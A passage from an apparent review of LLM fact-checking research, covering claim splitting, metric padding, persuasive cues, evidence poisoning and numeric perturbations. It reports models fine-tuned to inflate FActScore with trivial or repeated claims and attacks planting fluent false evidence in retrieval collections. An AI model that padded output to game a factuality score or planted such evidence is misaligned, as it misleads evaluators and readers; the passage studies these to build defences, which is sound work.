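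Stronger models seem to need splitting less. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting left GPT-4's performance almost unchanged but multiplied the cost by two to four. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each part comes with its own matching evidence, but can hurt when the verifier receives the same evidence for every part. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tested four open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Forcing short claims into fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) lowered accuracy, while splitting them into atomic claims brought accuracy much closer to that of a direct prompt. Splitting too little can also cause errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), verifiers often accepted a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

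Splitting can also change how often a verifier accepts answers without helping it tell supported answers from unsupported ones. When FActScore's method split the long Bing Chat answers into about 58 claims each, the share of supported answers that MiniCheck accepted rose from 23% to 87%, but the published figures imply that the share of unsupported answers it accepted also rose, from 19% to about 86%. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's acceptance of supported answers fell from 84% to 17%.

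### Raising the score with trivial truths

Anyone who can add text can raise a FActScore without correcting anything. If a source supports *s* of a text's *n* claims, adding *k* true ones changes the score to

(s + k) ÷ (n + k)

The biography of Yates scores 80% because one of its five claims, about an Academy Award, is false. Adding five true claims, that Yates was a person, had parents, lived in the twentieth century, worked with other people and made films, raises the score to nine out of ten, or 90%.

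Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to exploit this by writing biographies full of either trivial or repeated statements. They then scored the biographies with and without CORE, a filter that removes such claims before the check.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
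| Mistral 7B, trivial statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated statements | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated statements | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 has far less factual knowledge than Mistral, but its biographies with trivial statements easily outscored Mistral's ordinary ones. GPT-2 did worse with repetition, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

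CORE chooses which claims count. It never keeps two claims if one follows from the other, which removes repetition, and it requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the original text. Among the sets that meet these conditions, it picks the one with the greatest total weight, where a claim's weight is

w(claim) = −log P(claim | obvious facts)

The obvious facts are statements true of almost anyone, such as that the person exists. A claim that these facts make 99% likely has a weight of only 0.01, using natural logarithms, while one they make 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. The method also stops a model from gaining credit by listing every alternative. An ordinary splitter would divide the claim that a coin landed both heads and tails into one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. CORE keeps the combined claim, which scores zero.

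In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did when CORE was used. CORE relies on other models to estimate these probabilities and to decide which claims follow from others, so their mistakes affect its scores.

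Padding can also affect a system that returns a single verdict. Hu and colleagues combined the scores of the atomic claims with a harmonic mean, which low values pull down strongly, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. Suppose a false claim scores 0.1 and each true claim scores 0.9. With three true claims, the mean is 0.30 and the system rejects the text. With ten, it is 0.52 and the text passes. This may be why MiniCheck accepted so many faulty Bing Chat answers after splitting. GPT-4o-mini probably gave more extreme scores, and a single score of 0.001 would be enough to reject even a text with 58 claims.

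Requiring every claim to pass would make padding useless. But each additional claim is another chance for error, as is each step of a multi-hop claim, so the system would reject more true texts.

### False accounts made of true statements

Neither CORE nor a stricter rule helps when every statement is true and informative but the whole is false. Entailment, as Metropolitansky and Larson define it, means that a true text yields true claims. A verifier that accepts a text because its parts are true relies on the reverse:

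if claims a₁, a₂, …, aₙ are all true, then the text is true

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that would guarantee that splitting a text preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that does so could lose what the text implies.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studied false accounts that arise by accident. Llama 2 13B wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, and the biography's FActScore was 100%. Wikipedia supports both dates, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football coach of the same name.

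Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. Hanley's two dates fall into one group, but no single page supports both.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and gave models passages from which to write a biography. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama 2 13B scored 94.8% on FActScore but only 78.4% on the new D-FActScore. Tulu 2 13B dropped from 91.9% to 83.2%, which put it ahead of Llama, and a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT dropped from 98.3% to 92.1%. An automated version of D-FActScore measured only about half of Llama's drop, so grouping and checking the claims is harder for a model than for a person.

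*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of false accounts created by deliberately reordering events. In the true version of one example, Mike's violence comes before his breakup with Amy and her outing with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

The benchmark has 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts. GPT-4o-mini listed each summary's events in order, the researchers shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new text one event at a time, presenting each as the next thing that happened. They measured the shuffling as

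disorder = (pairs of events in the wrong order) ÷ (all pairs of events)

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a disorder of 0.1. In a manual check of 200 false texts, at least 96% differed in meaning from the original and at least 98% kept the events themselves intact, at every level of disorder.

The table shows how often each method scores a true summary above a false one (the area under the ROC curve), so random guessing would get 50%.

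| Method | Average | Disorder 0.80–0.90 | Disorder 0.05–0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 50.9% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.6% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole text | 58.7% | 61.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 63.5% | 65.8% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 64.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 69.1% | 57.9% |

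FActScore could not distinguish the texts at all, as expected from its design. The same model did better, but still poorly, when given the whole text.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptions, checks each claim, and then compares the order of the events in the text with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (1 − disorder) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

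where α is the share of claims that are events. A text with eight true events, two true descriptions and a disorder of 0.4 would score 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1, or 68%, compared with a FActScore of 100%.

DoveScore was built for this attack, but it beat a simple reading of the whole text by only one point. If each component worked perfectly, DoveScore would separate the true and false texts completely, because every false text has some events out of order. GPT-4o-mini must therefore have made many mistakes in extracting, checking or sorting the events. The best models of late 2026 would probably sort events more accurately, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test any model that strong.

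More recent work examines which facts are selected and what models infer from them. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of language models discussed news articles, and the facts that remained after the discussion could mislead readers if caveats, conditions or counterevidence had been lost. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that agents reading true posts can mistake a connection they inferred for one the posts establish. Removing the most influential posts weakened the agents' belief in a rumour, but putting the same posts among ordinary news reports did not reliably strengthen it. This suggests that much of the posts' effect came from the surrounding story.

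### Checking the relations between claims

To catch such accounts, a verifier would have to treat the connections between claims as claims themselves. It would need to check which statements are about the same person or event, the order of events, and whether one caused another. It would also need to keep the conditions, dates and speakers that limit each statement. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but neither D-FActScore nor DoveScore checks the causal link between them.

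A biography with 35 atomic claims has 595 pairs, so checking every possible connection would take a lot of computation. A practical system would probably check only the connections that the text states or that a typical reader would infer, and record whether each was stated or inferred. It would then look for evidence of the connection itself, since evidence for two events doesn't show that one led to the other. If it found none, the right verdict on the connection would be "not enough evidence", even if both events were supported.

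Omissions require a different search, because no connection in the text points to a missing caveat. The verifier would have to look for facts that would change a reader's conclusion, such as how Mary I regained her place in the succession. Finally, it would have to recombine the split claims. *The Warrant Gap* includes a step like this, which tests whether the reasoning from a split claim still holds for the full claim.

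## Which evidence a language model finds convincing

Most of the tests so far gave the verifier evidence for only one side of a claim. A web search on a disputed claim often returns pages on both sides, and a verifier that handles each small claim correctly can still accept the wrong page.

### Contested questions and edited web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which pages win. GPT-4 wrote contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers searched Google for pages on each side and kept the most relevant passage from each page. They then showed a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage, told it to use only that text, and recorded which side its answer took:

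win rate of a passage = (comparisons in which the answer took its side) ÷ (all its comparisons with passages on the other side)

Each passage faced at least five opponents, in both orders.

Next, another model edited the "yes" passages, changing one feature at a time. Some edits changed the style, for example by adding scientific references or making the wording more neutral or more technical. Others made the passage more relevant to the question, in one case just by adding an opening line that said which question the text was about. As a control, one edit added only "Thanks for reading!"

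The relevance edits raised win rates substantially compared with the control. The style edits made little difference or lowered them, and more confident wording didn't help either. The opening line is the most telling case because it adds no evidence. Another successful edit added a sentence stating the passage's position, but that also makes the passage clearer, so a model isn't obviously wrong to follow it.

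The models were Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, Claude Instant and GPT-4, all from 2023. On unedited pages, a page's similarity to the question strongly predicted its win rate for every model except GPT-4, an early hint that stronger models might rely less on similarity.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, object that the questions were not neutrally worded and could push a model towards one answer. This is a fair criticism of the raw answers, but it matters less for the comparison between edits, because the question stayed the same while the passage changed. A bigger limitation is that for some questions neither answer is wrong. For example, of the two pages on whether coral snakes live in Africa, one described Old World species and the other American ones.

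Triedman and Shmatikov tested nine models on neutral wordings of 107 debated issues. All nine changed position on many of the issues after reading arguments from authoritative sources. These are matters of opinion, so a change of position isn't an error in the way a changed verdict can be.

Asking a model what convinced it doesn't work well. Wan and colleagues found that models' ratings of how persuasive a passage was had little to do with how often they sided with it over a conflicting passage. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage its answer depended on most, then removed the passages one at a time to check. The model named the right passage, out of about nine, on 26% of questions.

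### Wording that looks rigorous

Newer models do respond to some features that the 2024 study would class as style. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity. One source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied how it presented its estimate. They measured how far the model moved towards it:

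reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (lone source's estimate − average of the other sources)

A reliance score of 0 means the model gave the other sources' figure, and 1 means it adopted the lone source's. In one thread, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while the lone source, an analyst, put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52% to 55%, a reliance score of 0.82 to 0.91.

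The analyst's figure came with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, which is impossible for a sample of 2,400 customers because sampling error alone would make the interval about 4 points wide. Across all six models, adding impossible statistics to a sensible description of the method had about 74% of the effect of adding valid ones. Technical jargon that didn't suit the subject had almost no effect, so sounding scientific wasn't enough to persuade the models.

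When the models saw the message alone and were told to review its statistics, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the thread, Sonnet questioned the interval in its written reasoning in only 29% of cases, and in about half of those it still endorsed the source. Even in isolation, the models mostly missed a subtler error, a p-value lower than the test could produce (GPT-5.4 did best, at 23%). They may have lacked the knowledge to catch that error, rather than failed to use it.

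Telling the models to check the numbers for consistency helped some of them. Claude Opus 4.5's reliance fell from 0.67 to 0.43 when the statistics were impossible, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 when they were valid. Sonnet's fell by about the same amount in both cases. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, which fits Sonnet, but Opus seems to have distinguished impossible statistics from valid ones at least some of the time.

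These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. A description of how someone obtained a number is a reason to believe it, whereas a reference that a language model has added to a web page may not be. The tasks and models also differed. But it is no longer safe to rely on the 2024 finding that models largely ignore signs of scientific care.

### Where the decisive passage stands

The position of evidence in a prompt can affect accuracy even when none of the evidence conflicts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) placed gold evidence at 11 points in prompts of four lengths, from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and filled the rest with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The table shows accuracy on FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia. Guessing would score 50%. The last three columns give the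 worst result across the four lengths.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69% | 52% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83% | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80% | 76% | 70% |

Qwen2.5 did worse with the evidence in the middle of the longest prompt than with no evidence. The larger models' performance dropped much less, and Qwen3 did worst with the evidence at the end. But an article about llamas is easy to recognise as irrelevant, so these findings may not apply to a prompt full of search results on the right topic.

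*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested stronger models on questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers moved that document through five positions and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. In English the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per position, a gap of 2 points could easily be chance.

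The order of the possible answers can also affect a model's choice, which is relevant to any verifier that picks from a list of verdicts. On multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by 2.2 to 8.1 points, depending on the prompt. Li and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length were almost unaffected by the order.

### Testing which side comes first

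When passages disagree, the basic test is to have the model judge the claim twice, with the passages in opposite orders, and count how often the verdict changes. Some models give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher should also repeat one order unchanged to measure how often the verdict changes anyway.

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) uses four versions of each test to separate the effect of a source's label from the model's existing preference for one answer, which a simple swap doesn't do. For example, an encyclopedia and a forum post might disagree about whether a film came out in 1968 or 1969. The last column shows invented log-odds scores for how strongly a model prefers 1968, with negative scores meaning that it prefers 1969.

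| Version | First passage | Second passage | Preference for 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum: 1969 | Encyclopedia: 1968 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Encyclopedia: 1968 | Forum: 1969 | 1.3 |
| 3 | Forum: 1968 | Encyclopedia: 1969 | −0.3 |
| 4 | Encyclopedia: 1969 | Forum: 1968 | −0.7 |

If e₁ to e₄ are the four scores, then

effect of the label = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) ÷ 4 = 0.8

effect of coming second = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) ÷ 4 = −0.2

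The model finds evidence more convincing when it is labeled as coming from an encyclopedia and when it appears first. The average of all four scores, 0.3, measures the model's preference for 1968 regardless of label or order, which may come from memory. Running only versions 1 and 2 would give an average of 1.1 and overstate the label's influence.

Fitch ran this design on a small open model, Gemma 4-e4b, with 13 pairs of words. The first passage had an advantage in all ten variants of the prompt, but the size of that advantage depended heavily on the wording. Swapping the order changed the odds of an answer by a factor of 1.4 in one variant and 5.9 in another. When a label such as "official guideline" favored one passage and the order favored the other, the label had about four times the effect. That ratio is a rough guide at best, because it comes from one small model and so few items.

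Models differ in which position they favour. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gave models four randomly shuffled passages about an ambiguous question and estimated that the first passage accounted for 59% of the passages' total contribution to the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 55% in GPT-OSS-20B. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), however, found that Qwen favours later passages. In *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026), which tested models that also handle images or speech, swapping the order of a correct and a conflicting text changed results by between −11.4 and +55.6 points. System designers therefore can't fix the problem by always putting the best evidence first.

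Reasoning models again do better. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that order affected them less than it affected other models, and affected OpenAI's o3-mini least. But order still affects some strong models. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a sound research design and a flawed copy, and they often picked the sound one in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its reasons for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it was usually not just lucky, but it failed to act on the same flaw when the order changed.

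### Named sources and claimed authority

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested models' preferences between kinds of source. They gave 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters two tables that disagreed on one detail about a fictional person, place or product. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the attributions shifted the probability of each answer. Because the subjects and sources were fictional, the answers couldn't depend on memorised facts or a real newspaper's reputation.

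All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Real source names can also have large effects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that preferences for particular sources sometimes completely overrode the content, and that simple instructions often failed to remove these preferences. A source's stated track record seems to count for less than it should. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable.

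### Repetition across pages

Repetition easily reversed these rankings. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against social media in three ways and measured how far each one moved the models from their original preference:

| Social media side | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.0 points |
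| One copy of the table, naming two users | 6.2 points |

The models responded mainly to an extra copy of the same source, whereas a careful reader would give more weight to a second, independent source.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found a more mixed pattern with false news reports. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of them after one report, 62% after three copies from one outlet and 90% after three copies from three outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted none when all three copies came from one outlet but 71% when they came from three. Gemini Pro accepted 50% when the reports from Reuters, AP and BBC News were identical, and at least 97% when their wording differed. The higher rate would be reasonable if the reports were independent, but different wording doesn't establish that, because anyone can reword a story.

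Naphade compared the effect of showing a model different web pages with that of showing it paraphrases of a single page, where all the evidence opposed the model's initial answer. Paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models tested, for example 70% of the time against 63% for Llama 3.1 70B. The difference may be partly an artefact, because the test allowed up to 10 passages but questions had fewer than five pages on each side on average, so the paraphrases may often have outnumbered the real pages. With only one or two passages, different pages changed the answer more often. Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained a passage on each side, which is a reason to search deliberately for opposing evidence.

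Naphade also reports that chain of thought made almost no difference, but the model was prompted to reason only after it had given a first answer, so this is a weak test of whether reasoning beforehand would help.

### Text written by language models

Search tools can favor text written by a language model before the verifier reads anything. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that neural search tools tend to rank such text above human text with a similar meaning. Keyword search doesn't do this when a person writes the query, but it does when a model has rephrased the query. Since many fact-checking systems have a model write the queries, keyword search may not protect them from this bias.

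*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers an explanation for why search tools favour text written by language models. The passages labelled as relevant in a search tool's training data tend to be more predictable and to use more distinctive terms than the others. Text written by language models has the same two properties, so the search tool scores it higher.

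A similar effect may occur when the model reads the results. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) compared how closely passages generated by Llama 2 13B and passages retrieved by a search matched the question. On one set of questions, the word-overlap score was 0.19 for the generated passages and 0.12 for the retrieved ones. If models favour passages that closely match the question, as Wan and colleagues found, that alone would lead them to favour generated text, whether or not it was true.

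### When using a cue is a mistake

Some of these preferences are reasonable. A source's record is evidence, and probability theory gives a way to say how much:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose a national statistics office is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and an anonymous account is right 60% of the time. A report from the office multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, and a report from the account multiplies them by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Three independent accounts that agree multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, which is still less than 9. If two of them copied the third, the three together multiply the odds by only 1.5.

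By this standard, a model should move towards a view that independent sources agree on, without counting copies as extra sources. A passage's position should make no difference if the passages have been shuffled, although in an unshuffled list a high rank might reflect how a search engine rated its quality. A passage can be relevant to the claim without being true. A description of the method deserves weight only if the reported numbers are consistent with it.

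Schuster and colleagues decline to recommend ranking sources by trustworthiness, since special interests can capture governments and an individual sometimes knows more than an institution. Some systems rank them anyway. A prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) tells the model to prefer government and university sites, peer-reviewed journals and major news outlets to blogs and social media. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) uses published ratings of news outlets, and acknowledges that these ratings don't vary by topic, although an outlet's reliability may.

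Asking models to judge credibility themselves has achieved little so far. In a small trial, *ConflictScore* (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b to rate its documents before answering, which raised its score from 85.03 to 85.19. The effect of repetition is easier to reduce. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this removed 79% of the effect of repetition when a government source conflicted with an unattributed table, and kept 73% of the model's original preference for the government source. The instruction alone was usually not enough. Deciding what a verifier should answer when good sources still disagree is a separate problem.

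### Contaminated evidence and filters

All these cues become more dangerous if someone plants false evidence where the system will find it. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, had a language model write fluent false evidence about the claims in two datasets, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, and added it to the collections that the system searched. RAWFC has three possible verdicts, while the larger LIAR-RAW has six, from true to blatantly false.

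The planted sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC collection and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW. In the worst case, on LIAR-RAW, they filled 35.2% of the top 10 search results and lowered the verifier's F1 score from 0.280 to 0.148, a relative loss of 46.9%. The largest loss on RAWFC was 15.2%. These figures come from single training runs, but LIAR-RAW scores also fell by about half when averaged over five runs.

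The result has limited relevance to prompted language models because the verifier was a fine-tuned DeBERTa. The researchers contaminated its training evidence but gave it clean evidence at test time. The experiment therefore shows that false evidence can spoil a verifier's training, which isn't a risk for a prompted verifier not trained on the collection. A prompted verifier is exposed to false evidence when it searches. Qazi and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which a few planted passages per question made GPT-4 give the attacker's answer at least 90% of the time. *Fact2Fiction* (2025) reports that such attacks work poorly against fact-checking agents that split claims into parts, but it also presents an attack designed for those agents.

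Qazi and colleagues tested filters that pass 10 of 20 retrieved sentences to the verifier. They based their own filter, GLAD, on the assumption that genuine evidence about a claim is coherent. It removes sentences that stand out from the other results in meaning or vocabulary. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs for each of two search models.

| Dataset and search model | Clean | Contaminated | RAGDefender | TrustRAG | GLAD |
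|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.545 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.226 | 0.239 |

The share of the damage that a filter repairs is

recovery = (F1 with the filter − contaminated F1) ÷ (clean F1 − contaminated F1)

On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73% of the loss with one search model and 80% with the other. On RAWFC, the losses were so small compared with the variation between runs that the recovery percentages mean little, and one of them is 139%. RAGDefender, which had detected 94% of planted text in earlier work on cruder attacks, detected only 27% to 38% here. GLAD detected 70% to 86%, and it changed scores on clean collections by no more than 0.012.

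The attacker in this test knew nothing about the filter. An attacker who knew how it worked could match the vocabulary of the genuine results, or plant enough sentences to outnumber them, in which case GLAD might remove the genuine evidence instead. Trusting the majority could also make a system discard the one accurate page among many that repeat an error. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, finds that current defences deal mainly with fabricated evidence and targeted planting. They are still inadequate against several other methods, including attacks that need only a single document and attacks on the search.

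## Numbers, dates and comparisons

A claim can match its evidence in every word except one number. If the evidence gives a company's revenue as $5 million, a claim that it was $50 million is false, but a verifier that relied on word overlap would accept it.

Most tests of this weakness use *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 15,514 real claims with quantities or dates, already judged by 45 fact-checking organisations. About 58% are false, 19% true and 23% "conflicting", which usually means partly right. The evidence comes from web searches that left out more than 150 fact-checking sites, so a verifier can't simply copy a professional's verdict. The best system in 2024, a RoBERTa model trained on financial figures and then fine-tuned, reached a macro-F1 of 58%. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 reached 47% and GPT-4 reached 37%.

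### Six ways to alter a number

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in QuanTemp's true and false claims and checked the results by hand. Three of their six types of change have two versions, one that leaves a true claim true and one that makes it false. The other three produce only claims labelled false.

| Change | Original | Still true | Now false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
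| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Random number | 100,000 | – | 423,823 |
| Minus sign | 4% | – | −4% |
| Hidden number | 100,000 | – | ###### |

Each model received the claim with its evidence and had to answer "true" or "false". Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote out their reasoning before answering. The next table shows how often models accepted unaltered true claims and how often they rejected claims made false by an alteration.

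| Model | Unaltered, accepted | Words | Approximation | Range | Random | Minus sign | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 86% | 94% | 92% | 89% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 84% | 95% | 93% | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 69% | 88% | 82% | 91% | 63% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86% | 78% | 89% | 88% | 88% | 34% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 87% | 69% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 32% | 11% |

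Gemini looks strongest on approximations and ranges until one checks what it did with the versions that stayed true:

| Model | Words, accepted | Approximation, accepted | Range, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 61% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 72% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 79% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 85% | 81% | 79% |

Gemini rejected 93% of the wrong ranges but also 56% of the right ones, which means much of its success on the wrong ones came from a tendency to reject ranges in general. Average accuracy on wrong and right ranges was 69% for Gemini and 83% for both GPT-5 and Qwen3.

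The open models did worse on numbers written as words. Llama accepted 31% of the false numbers, which were typically 10% too high. Not all of these acceptances are clear mistakes. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the difference between a claim of $330,000 and evidence of $300,000 was minor, and a human fact-checker might sometimes allow that much rounding.

Qwen3 also reasoned at greater length before wrong verdicts, averaging 876 tokens, compared with 397 before right ones. On one claim about 34,000 veterans, it wrote nearly 7,000 tokens and repeated the evidence's figure of 23,000 198 times. Harder cases may explain both the errors and the length, as with multi-hop claims.

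### Examples and warnings in the prompt

Adding one true and one false example to the prompt made Llama 3.3 worse at catching false ranges (58%, down from 82%) but better at accepting true ones (86%, up from 70%). The examples mainly made it more likely to answer "true". GPT-5's scores moved by less than 4 points on every change.

Aarnes and Setty also tried a prompt that warned of mismatched numbers and gave one short example of each change. Their main results for this prompt cover only Qwen3 32B and Gemini. With reasoning on, Gemini's score on minus signs rose from 59% to 88%. Without reasoning, Qwen3's score on hidden numbers rose from 16% to 68%, while Gemini's rose only from 26% to 29%.

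The correct answer to all six examples was "false", so the prompt also pushed models towards that answer. Gemini with reasoning accepted 72% of unaltered true claims without the warning and 63% with it. One of the examples was the claim that Wembley Stadium has a seating capacity of "######". This example does more to show the model how the test's designers label such claims than to warn it about a danger.

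### Training on altered claims

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, October 2026) reports that fine-tuning small models on altered claims is a much stronger remedy. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The training method, QLoRA, freezes the model's weights in a compressed 4-bit form and adds small matrices that can change. If W is a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the tuned model uses

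W + BA

where B has *d* rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and *k* columns. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A small added layer turns the model's output into a verdict, and training penalises the model according to how little probability it gave the correct one.

Half of the training examples were original claims. The other half were altered claims, each paired with the original claim's evidence and labelled with the new correct verdict. No altered version of a test claim appeared in training.

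| Model | Unaltered true claims | Unaltered false claims | Altered, now false | Altered, still true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78% | 95% | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 91% | 74% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 86% | 94% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on unaltered claims | 96% | 97% | 9% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on both | 93% | 97% | 98% | 91% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on both | 85% | 95% | 88% | 87% |

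Ordinary fine-tuning (fourth row) improved Qwen3's accuracy on unaltered claims, and it would have seemed an excellent verifier if tested only on those. But it then accepted about 91% of the claims whose numbers no longer matched the evidence. The untuned model had rejected 63% of them, so fine-tuning removed most of its ability to catch these mismatches.

This verifier can't have been comparing the numbers, so it must have used something the edits left intact, such as the claim's subject, its phrasing or its general resemblance to the evidence. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it learned to confirm a claim's surface form. They didn't test it without evidence, so it's still unclear which cue it used. Whichever it was, a language model from 2025 learned a shortcut from a fact-checking dataset, much as BERT did from FEVER.

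Training on both kinds of claim prevented the collapse, and the resulting model did better than GPT-5.4 Pro in all four columns, so it had not just learned to label claims false more often. But it was trained on thousands of claims from the same dataset, altered by the same program, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro was given only an instruction.

### What the 74% average hides

GPT-5.4 Pro's 74% is an average of very different scores:

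| Change | Test claims | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3 8B, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | 216 | 86% | 96% |
| Approximation | 139 | 93% | 96% |
| Range | 190 | 93% | 96% |
| Random number | 216 | 90% | 100% |
| Minus sign | 52 | 39% | 98% |
| Hidden number | 216 | 17% | 100% |

The number is hidden in 21% of these claims, which account for about 17 points of the 24-point gap between the two models. GPT-5.4 Pro averages about 90% on the four changes that leave a readable positive number, and the small model averages 97%.

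A claim with its number hidden is probably not false. "Wembley Stadium has a seating capacity of ######" gives no capacity, so evidence of 90,000 seats neither supports nor refutes it. A verifier with a third option should label the claim uncheckable. If it must choose between "true" and "false", "false" makes sense if unsupported claims count as false, and "true" makes sense if the rest of the sentence is right. When tested on a claim that state offices had bought "more than $########" in vehicles, Gemini filled the gap with a figure of over $11 million from the evidence and answered "true".

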